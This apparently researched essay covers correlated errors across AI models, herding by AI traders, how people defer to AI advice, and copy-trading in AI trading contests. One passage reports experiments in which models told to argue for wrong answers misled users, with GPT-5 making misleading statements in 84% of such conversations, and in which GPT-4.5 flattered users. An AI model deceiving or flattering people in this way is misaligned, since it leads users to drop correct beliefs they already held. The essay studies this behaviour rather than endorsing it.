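People can all make the same mistake at once without copying each other or taking part in a market. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question and get advice that is right 90% of the time. If each has a separate adviser whose errors are independent, about 100 people get a wrong answer, and the number will almost always be between 80 and 120. If they all use one model that gives everyone the same answer, the expected number of wrong answers is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that nobody gets one and a 10% chance that all 1,000 people do.

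Using different models would spread the risk if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this, measures how often two models that both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly pick the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

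More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Being from the same company raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 points on the other. Someone who switches from one leading company's model to another's therefore gets only slightly more independent advice.

Random guessing is a low standard, though, because many questions have one tempting wrong answer that people would choose even if they answered independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter method. Each model answers every question five times, and the researchers use the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to that question would match anyway. This helps show whether two models are unusually alike. But for a user who gets the same wrong answer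 from two models, it makes no difference whether the models share training data or the question is misleading.

Several studies have tested whether a majority vote among models removes their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of three language tests. In two of the tests, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in the third they choose the more plausible of two explanations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions.

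| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the legal questions. But the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a vote couldn't identify the model that was right.

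These comparisons somewhat understate the benefit of voting, because the researchers picked the best model after seeing the results, while a user has to choose beforehand. The nine models in Kohli's MNLI test averaged about 67.5% accuracy, so the vote beat a randomly picked model by about 4.5 points on average. Kohli also counted the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

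A high correlation can also come from the way a study measures error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Subtracting the same outcome from every forecast makes the errors correlate, even if the forecasts are unrelated. For example, if half of the events happen and two forecasters give unrelated probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors have a correlation of 0.86.

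All three models in the same study overestimated the probability of events, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Spiro looked for signs that this error had spread to people by following 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus from before ChatGPT's launch to after it. After accounting for the forecasts' movement towards the truth, Spiro found no detectable movement towards the models' answers. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

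### Similar answers to open questions

Models can also give similar answers to questions that have no wrong answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. They repeated the test with 15 newer models and found many rare metaphors and one dominant one, a river, which appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. The original study counted two answers as alike if they passed a similarity threshold, but 20% to 32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas about the same prompt also passed it. Nobody had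 collected human answers for comparison, and people may write about rivers too.

For a user, the 80.5% matters more than the disagreement over how many groups there are. Someone who asks three models for an original metaphor and takes the first answer from each will probably get at least two river metaphors. But they can ask for something unusual, which is much easier than getting a model to correct a mistake it doesn't detect.

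### What a second, third or fifth model adds

As with copying several leaders, the value of asking several advisers depends on how correlated their errors are. Suppose n advisers each estimate a number, their errors have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n²:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

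As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but ρ remains. The table shows the variance of the average as a percentage of one adviser's variance.

| Advisers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 64% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% | 60% |

If advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five advisers reduces the variance of the error to 68% of a single adviser's, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. The standard deviation falls by about 18% instead of 55%. Two advisers with independent errors would do better than any number of advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6.

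Dividing one adviser's variance by the variance of the group's average gives the number of independent advisers that would be as useful as the group. Five advisers with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a similar correlation, about 0.52, among five models classifying software, which made them worth 1.6 independent evaluations. Kohli's nine models were worth 2.2 votes on MNLI, and at the correlation found there, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. The corresponding figures for human annotators on the three tests ranged from 4.0 to 5.8.

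Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose five models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, an answer all five agreed on would be right 99.9% of the time. Now suppose they all give one shared answer on 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest. The correlation between any two models' errors is then 0.6, and an answer all five agree on is right 84% of the time, only slightly more often than one model's answer.

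Real models did somewhat better than this example. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed on an MNLI item, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with only about 63% for the majority answer when they disagreed. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, and someone who gets conflicting answers about a medicine has good reason to ask a pharmacist.

The formula applies only to errors that vary around the truth. If every adviser overestimates by 10%, so does their average. Spiro's three models all overestimated how many events would happen, and averaging their forecasts would not have corrected this.

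A user who takes the top five models from a leaderboard may get even less than the table suggests, because highly ranked models are often closely related. Seven of Arena's top ten in September 2026 were versions of Claude. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes choosing each additional model for the information it adds to those already chosen, so a slightly weaker but less similar model may add more than the next one on the list. Users can't calculate how much each model adds, but they can choose models from different developers. For an important decision, it is probably more useful to ask one good model and check its answer against the law, the medicine's leaflet or a person who knows the subject.

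### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

In the best-known experiment, AI models herded less than finance professionals. Hansen and Lee gave four models the same task as a 2009 study, in which 32 professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100, using private signals that were right 70% of the time. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

In one version, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so traders always did best by following their own signals. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price moved slowly and following the crowd sometimes paid off. The models followed their own signals in 97% of these decisions and the professionals in 51%. In a cascade, a trader would make the same trade whichever signal they received. Cascades made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20%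 of the professionals'.

The models avoided herding partly because they ignored useful information. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset from their own signal and did not consider what earlier trades revealed. In the version with the slow price, herding would have been the better choice in just over a third of decisions, but the models never did it. After Hansen and Lee told them when herding was best, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that trains an AI model to maximise profit may therefore also train it to herd.

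The same study contains an example of common error. In the main experiment, white was the good signal and blue the bad one. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision. If thousands of investors had relied on that model, they would all have traded the wrong way at once without copying anyone. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models, was unaffected, so newer models may be less prone to this mistake.

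Simulated markets show a similar pattern. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders usually kept prices close to the asset's underlying value, and any bubbles were weaker than in markets with only human traders. But the AI traders' final results were more alike than people's. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, likewise found that AI traders varied less than people. If traders are similar, a market that is calm while their shared view is right may become unstable when that view turns out to be wrong.

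Results also depend on the model and the market. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) instructed half of its 32 simulated traders to follow the crowd. Of the four models tested, only Qwen clearly did so, switching earlier to the majority's trading style. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders became more likely to sell an asset once its price had risen above what they paid, a well-known human bias. Many traders with the same bias could sell at the same time without watching each other. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that markets with AI traders could behave in many different ways, making it hard to predict whether a bubble will form.

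*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

### What financial authorities have warned about

Central banks worry that AI systems will react in the same way at the same time. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank of England examined what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information. The Bank warned that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify market swings and make it harder for firms to find cash when they need it. Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025) quotes Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as saying in February 2025 that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk".

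Hansen and Lee's results are compatible with these warnings because the study defined herding more narrowly, as a model ignoring its own signal to follow other traders. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI could make firms' methods more alike and their trades more correlated. Each trader in the experiment received a separate signal, but if thousands of investors give the same model the same news, they have no separate signals to follow.

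Herding is only one of the authorities' concerns about AI. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports warnings from the Financial Stability Board and from US and Canadian regulators that focused on high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks. The statements about herding describe what could happen and do not measure how much herding AI has caused.

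### When it matters that others have the same advice

Advice is rival if it becomes less valuable to one person as others use it. A tip about an underpriced share is rival, because early buyers raise the price for later ones. Medical facts are non-rival. If a million people learn from a model that two medicines are dangerous together, the last benefits as much as the first. Crowding therefore affects only rival advice, while common error affects both kinds.

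Advice on job applications is partly rival. A model's advice to correct spelling mistakes helps every applicant avoid looking careless. But if 200 people applying for one job ask it for a memorable opening sentence and most get the same one, that sentence won't stand out. Some advice becomes rival only when many people act on it together, such as when an assistant recommends the same quiet restaurant to all its users. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Raghavan in which people competing with each other can do better by choosing a different AI model from their competitors than by choosing the most accurate one.

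Kim and colleagues also simulated employers screening job applicants, using 20 AI models to score real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used different AI models, around 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because all the firms would pick the same people. Some of those rejected were probably unsuitable, but a good applicant whom the model underrated would not get an interview at any firm.

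The results changed when each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found a job were most likely to get one they preferred when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. However, applying to 30 firms instead of one made applicants only about twice as likely to find a job when all firms used the same model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

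The firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models from several companies. These models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but the models were also more accurate, and the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. The same can be true when many people switch to a better adviser. Suppose each of 1,000 tenants has a 60% chance of judging their rights correctly alone and an 80% chance with a good model. Following the model cuts the expected number of mistakes from 400 to 200, even if many of the remaining mistakes are the same.

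AI users also have some protection that copiers lack. Everyone who copies a leader receives the same trades, but people ask an AI model different questions, so a model that is wrong about one point of tenancy law misleads only those who ask about it. The protection disappears when many people face the same question at once, such as whether to sell during a market crash or withdraw money from a bank. A bank with enough cash for ordinary withdrawals could fail if a popular model wrongly advised most of the bank's customers to withdraw their money on the same day. Customers who had never used the model could also lose access to their money.

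## How far people defer to an adviser once they have chosen it

A popular adviser's mistake harms people only if they act on it. In experiments, people often followed an AI model that was wrong, and they learned to rely on it less only when someone showed them the right answers. But people also reject good advice, so deferring more would sometimes help them.

### Weight on advice

When advice is a number, researchers usually measure its influence like this:

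weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone thinks a used car is worth $8,000, an adviser values it at $10,000, and the person settles on $9,000. They moved $1,000 of the $2,000 gap toward the adviser's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI assistant and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. A statistical model fitted to data from the same experiment estimated both weights at 0.55, so figures from studies that use different methods are hard to compare. When people saw recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first forecast a weight of only 0.35.

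A high weight can be perfectly sensible. If the person's errors and the adviser's errors are independent and average zero, the most accurate final estimate uses:

best weight = person's error variance / (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

If the typical error is $2,000 for the car owner's estimates and $1,000 for the adviser's, the best weight on the adviser's figure is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Moving halfway to the adviser's figure leaves a typical error of about $1,120, which is worse than accepting that figure outright.

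For questions with a right answer, researchers count how often people follow correct and incorrect advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions. By that definition, someone who always follows a model that is right 95% of the time overrelies on it in the other 5% of cases, even if they had no way to tell which those were. Their reliance is still justified if following the model gives better results than their alternatives, after accounting for the time and effort of checking. Trust is an attitude, so a person can distrust a chatbot and still rely on it because they are in a hurry.

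### When the platform chooses whom people follow

People who follow a trader may already share that trader's tastes, so similar trades don't prove influence. In *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, Hull and Qi separate influence from shared tastes on a Nordic social trading platform where customers place their own orders. The data cover about 5.7 million trades by 32,000 users between 2014 and early 2023.

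The platform made new customers follow some of its own employees by default. Hull and Qi identified seven of these employees who also traded, and they treat the assignment as close to random, because it depended on when a customer joined and not on the customer's interests. Customers were 15.4 percentage points more likely to follow one of them than another popular trader. In its simplest form, the method divides one difference by another:

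effect of following = difference in overlap / difference in the share of people following

Overlap is the share of a follower's securities that the popular trader also held, bought or sold in the same month. If a follower holds A, B and C and the trader holds B, C, D and E, the overlap is two-thirds. The table shows the results alongside an ordinary comparison of followers and non-followers.

| Measure | Average overlap with a followed trader | Increase, ordinary comparison | Increase, using default follows |
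|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings | 3.5% | 2.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Purchases | 1.7% | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Sales | 2.4% | 1.2 points | 4.6 points |

The ordinary comparison seems to overstate influence on purchases, perhaps because people follow traders who like the same shares. The effect on sales is much larger. Hull and Qi suggest that followers respond more to pessimism, but the seven employees also made more than six times as many sales as purchases, so followers had more sales to copy.

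These estimates are less secure than those from a true experiment. The method produces an effect of 3.8 points by multiplying a raw difference in overlap of only about 0.6 points by more than six. It would also multiply any difference that arose for other reasons. For example, the employees were more likely than other popular traders to trade the company's own products, which many customers may have bought anyway. However, followers tended to trade about a day after the people they followed, and the effects also appeared in customers' first month on the platform, before most had time to drop the default follows.

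Even if the estimates are right, most followers did not defer much. Their holdings mostly differed from those of the people they followed. They were also selective, copying index funds but not highly leveraged products, whereas automatic copying removes this selectiveness. Those who followed 37 people or fewer were more than twice as responsive to each one as those who followed more.

Followers rarely left. About 70% of the links in 2023 still existed in 2025, although some followers may have stopped reading the notifications.

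Hull and Qi do not estimate how following affected people's returns. They report that traders affiliated with the platform traded more than other popular traders, but did not earn a significantly better performance rating. *Finfluencers*, a study of posts on a stock-picking platform, found that most financial influencers produced negative abnormal returns and that the unskilled ones attracted large followings. An adviser's influence on what people trade is therefore not evidence that those people gain from following the adviser.

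### Following an AI model that is wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to discount a bad AI adviser. Participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an AI model and could change their answers.

The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and for a wrong answer with others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. The table shows how many switched to the model's answer on the fifth question.

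| Fifth question | Feedback | Model had been right | Model had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant was confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row from the model made no detectable difference to whether people followed the fifth. The 10-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance. The results for confident participants are more striking than those for unsure participants, who would have switched about 40% of the time by guessing. The confident participants had been right, and many still switched after seeing the model's answer.

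Trust started high and fell only when people saw errors, although the researchers had expected it to build gradually. In a later experiment with GPT-5 and human advisers, participants who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human's answer 50% of the time.

Knowledge gives people some protection against wrong advice. Across the experiments, people who were 90% confident in a correct answer switched to the model's wrong one about 60% of the time, while people equally confident in a wrong answer switched to the model's correct one about 77% of the time. At 50% confidence, the difference almost disappeared. People most often ask for advice on subjects they know little about, where they are least protected against wrong answers.

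These percentages show that users often fail to notice when a model misleads them. They don't measure how often ordinary assistants do this, because Jones and colleagues chose difficult questions and told the models to deceive people.

An AI answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about tiny visual details in films, and the AI model almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people answered "I don't know" 36% of the time when they had no AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it.

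In the third experiment, access to the model cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one made them consult the model slightly less and raised the share of correct answers to 17%. That was still far below the 33% that people without AI got right under the same payments. When the model's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, people declined to answer only 1% of the time without payments and 7% with them.

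### Whether a high rank makes people defer more

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of leaderboard rank on how far people follow an AI model's advice. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites several related experiments, mostly with simpler decision systems, in which information about a system's accuracy could increase reliance on it. Jones and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people rely more on messages they believe come from credible human sources, including experts. But they found no earlier study of persuasion by language models that systematically varied the model's stated or observed accuracy.

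A high rank might influence people as a claim of accuracy does, but many people don't know the rankings or don't believe them. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about AI leaderboards. Five had known little or nothing about them. Participants generally distrusted the rankings but used them as a rough guide, and seven chose models mainly because colleagues or other people they trusted recommended them. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and a colleague's recommendation may be based on a leaderboard.

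An experiment could show everyone the same mixture of right and wrong answers and randomly describe the model as first, tenth or unranked. If the "first" label made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, it would raise trust without improving judgement. A large effect would be hard to justify, since Arena's first-placed model in November 2026 would have won just under 54% of votes against the tenth.

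### Persuasive advice and accurate advice

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The models shifted people's views on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

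The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt the other side had lied or made things up (0.05). A user who finds an answer convincing has therefore learned little about whether it is true.

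Persuasive chatbots can still be accurate. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people, and LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the earlier study, and 95.7% of its claims met the accuracy threshold.

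In the 2026 experiments, participants could also donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI model gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither group's new donations differed detectably from the control group's. The effect on political views also shrank, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

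Those models were trying to persuade. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people divided £97 between themselves and charity, and their final donations were about the same whether an AI model, a person or nobody advised them. The AI and human advisers recommended almost identical amounts, about £36. People can prefer an adviser without changing what they do, and a preference vote on a leaderboard doesn't measure deference.

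### Warnings and sources

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made the chatbot less persuasive. A more general warning may do less. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, yet most unsure participants still followed the adviser's advice. Everyone received that warning, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed the advice even more without it.

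Showing sources has mixed effects. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that access to sources may help people spot incorrect answers, but also that citations can raise trust even when the sources barely support the claim. The protection depends on users opening the source, since a citation they only see may mislead them. According to the same review, "cognitive forcing", such as making people decide before they see the AI's answer, may reduce overreliance but takes more effort.

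### Why people stop checking

The better an adviser is, the less each check is worth. Checking makes sense when:

chance of a mistake × chance that checking finds it × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

More mistakes can get through when a model becomes more accurate, because users may stop checking its answers. Suppose a check costs $2 of someone's time and always catches any mistake, and a missed mistake costs $100. Checking is worthwhile if the model is wrong more than 2% of the time. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, a sensible user spends $2,000 checking 1,000 answers and catches all 50 mistakes. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the same user stops checking and misses all ten mistakes, which cost $1,000. The user is still $1,000 better off than with the less accurate model.

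If the better model's error rate later rises to 5%, perhaps because the user starts asking about a new subject, the unchecked mistakes cost $5,000 per 1,000 answers. Because the user no longer checks the answers, they also lack the feedback that would reveal the problem. Even someone who means to keep checking may lose concentration after hundreds of correct answers.

Real users may stop checking sooner than they should. *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and gave worse answers. It also mentions people who trusted a chatbot over a web search because the chatbot's answers "sounded reasonable".

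Automation makes checking easier to skip, because a copied trade or an agent's action takes effect without the user's approval. The user has to remember to check, and may do so only after the money is lost or the email is sent.

### A familiar name with a new model

Users tend to trust a name such as ChatGPT, but the company can replace the model behind it. The new model may be better overall but worse at the task a particular user cares about. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared answers to people seeking advice about everyday well-being, and GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. An app that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 could have given its users worse personal advice, even though GPT-5 has higher benchmark scores.

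Models can also differ in how they influence people. Jones and colleagues had to replace GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 in their last experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. But when it argued for a wrong answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. It also never gave up its assigned position, while GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of conversations when arguing for a wrong answer. A user who had learned that GPT-4.5 backed down when challenged would have drawn the wrong conclusion from GPT-5's persistence.

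People may rely too much on an AI adviser's past record. In the same experiment, people followed GPT-5 in 90% of final conversations if it had always been right before, and in 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. This may be because people expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. That expectation is reasonable while the model stays the same, but not when a company replaces the model and keeps the name.

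No experiment appears to have measured how quickly users adjust to such a change, but it could take a long time. Suppose the new model is right only 70% of the time on a user's subject, and the user finds out whether it was right for one answer in ten. After 50 questions, the user has found out about five answers, and there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all five were right.

Copiers face a similar risk when a leader changes strategy, because the leader's past returns stay on the profile. But a copier can see the new trades, while someone using an AI app may see only slightly different prose.

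### When people should defer more

People sometimes do worse by trusting their own judgement than by following an adviser. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice in exactly 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Overall, they were right about 64% of the time, 11 percentage points less often than if they had always followed the system.

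The way the system presented its advice changed how often people followed it, but did not help them tell good advice from bad. From one version to another, the share of correct advice they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of incorrect advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Their accuracy rose from about 62% to 67% because the system was usually right and they deferred to it more. With a system that was usually wrong, the same change would have lowered accuracy.

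Dietvorst and colleagues, whose 2015 work Jones and colleagues cite, found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even though the algorithm was more accurate. They called this algorithm aversion. Other studies have found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm.

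Jones and colleagues' last experiment suggests that errors damage trust in AI more than trust in people. When advisers were right only half the time, the share of participants who followed GPT-5 fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while the share who followed human advisers fell from 50% to 45%. The loss of trust was justified, because each question had two possible answers and a coin toss would have done as well. The same reaction would be a mistake if the model were right 90% of the time and the user only 70%.

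Experts can underuse advice too, as in the studies mentioned earlier in which an AI model working alone outperformed doctors who had access to it. A doctor may have good reasons to overrule a model, such as something the patient said that the model didn't have. To find out whether those reasons are good enough, the doctor would have to record each disagreement and later check which judgment was correct.

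## What happened when AI models were ranked as traders and copied

AI models have also competed as traders in public contests, and several services let customers copy them. The results resemble those for human traders. The leaders of one contest did badly in the next, and someone who started copying a leader late could lose money while the leader still showed a profit. In a longer test, AI-chosen portfolios beat the stock market over six months but did not do significantly better than similar shares. Reported returns for AI portfolios on the app Autopilot are better, but the published figures don't show what their copiers earned.

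### Alpha Arena's first season

In Alpha Arena, a contest that ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. The contest is unrelated to the Arena leaderboard. The models, all now old, were two from China (Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.1) and four from the United States (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

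According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, every two to three minutes each model received the latest prices and trading volumes for six coins, some technical indicators and the state of its own account. It could bet on a price rising or falling, hold a position or close it, and it chose its own leverage. For each trade, it had to set a profit target, a stop-loss (a price at which to accept the loss) and a confidence score. The models had the same instructions and no access to news.

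One of Claude's trades shows how much leverage mattered. On 19 October, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000 in an account worth about $10,300. It set a target of $111,000 and a stop-loss of $106,361. Over the next 16 hours, it reviewed the position 443 times and held it until the price reached the target. Bitcoin had risen 2.8%, and the trade made about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account. If bitcoin had fallen 1.5% to the stop-loss, Claude would have lost about 10% of the account.

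Claude still finished the season with a loss of 42%. Only Qwen and DeepSeek made a profit, according to the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025). Qwen ended with $12,231, and GPT-5 came last with $4,126. *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* (Malik, 2025) gives GPT-5 a slightly larger loss, which would leave it with about $3,730.

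### What late copiers would have earned

The models' trades were public, so other companies could offer to copy them. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* gives instructions for one of these services, HyperDash. Customers pasted in the address of a model's account, chose how much money to commit and could limit leverage. Another service, Coinpilot, let customers copy all six models from 20 October. Blockchain News' *TryCoinPilot Launches 6 LLM Copy-Trading Strategies* (2025) repeats a claim from that day that customers copying DeepSeek and Grok had made money on average, but Grok went on to lose 58% of its starting capital.

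The table compares the final balances with those on two earlier dates. The earlier balances come from Datawallet and ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* (2025). The last two columns show what a copier would have gained or lost by joining on each date and matching the model's percentage return until the end.

| Model | 27 October | 31 October | Final | Joined 27 October | Joined 31 October |
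|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $18,014 | $13,121 | $12,231 | −32% | −7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $22,031 | $14,764 | $10,489 | −52% | −29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $12,122 | $8,835 | $5,799 | −52% | −34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,077 | $3,307 | $5,445 | +34% | +65% |
| Grok 4 | $10,911 | $6,119 | $4,208 | −61% | −31% |
| GPT-5 | $3,845 | $2,473 | $4,126 | +7% | +67% |

DeepSeek led on both dates. Datawallet's summary puts its gain at 46%, while its table says 48%. Someone who joined when DeepSeek was up 46% would have lost about 28% by the end:

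copier's return = 10,489 / 14,600 − 1 ≈ −28%

Someone who started copying DeepSeek on 27 October would have lost more than half their money in a week. DeepSeek still gained 5% over the whole season, because it had made its profits before that date.

On both dates, only copiers of the two models at the bottom would have made money. The models often bet in different directions, and Datawallet reports that Gemini kept about half its exposure in bets on falling prices. Such bets would have started to make money when prices began to fall. The ranking on 27 October may have reflected which models had bet on rising prices more than which ones traded well, so this result doesn't mean that copying the worst trader is a good strategy.

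These calculations assume that copiers got the same prices as the models and paid no extra charges. The models' own fees were already high. By 31 October, Qwen had paid $1,565 in fees, almost 16% of its starting capital.

It is unclear how much money people put into copying the models. DefiLlama's *Coinpilot* puts the total value of trades made through that service at about $316 million. But this covers every trader its customers copied, and leverage makes the value of trades much larger than the money customers put in.

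### A copy button beside the leaderboard

Four days after the season ended, the cryptocurrency exchange BingX (2025) announced its own contest between the same six models, each again with $10,000. Customers could copy any of them with one click. As on TraderWagon, they could do this in the same place they saw the ranking.

BingX told customers that because every model started with the same amount, "the strategy, not luck or leverage, determines who ranks highest". But equal starting amounts don't remove luck. If two people bet $10 against each other on a coin toss, one wins by chance. The models also chose how much risk to take, as they had in Alpha Arena.

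Some of BingX's other advice was more useful. It recommended starting with a small amount, spreading money across two or three models and looking at a model's largest fall as well as its profit. It also said it ranked models by risk-adjusted return. But it advised customers to review results weekly and move money from a model that "loses consistency" to a stronger performer. If a week's results are mostly luck, a customer who follows this advice will be chasing performance.

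### Whether the ranking lasted

In its next round, in November and December 2025, Nof1 switched to US technology stocks and ran four contests. According to ForkLog, the first gave models market news and a memory, the second asked them to protect their capital, the third showed them their rivals' results, and the fourth required high leverage on every trade. Eight models took part, and each received $10,000 per contest.

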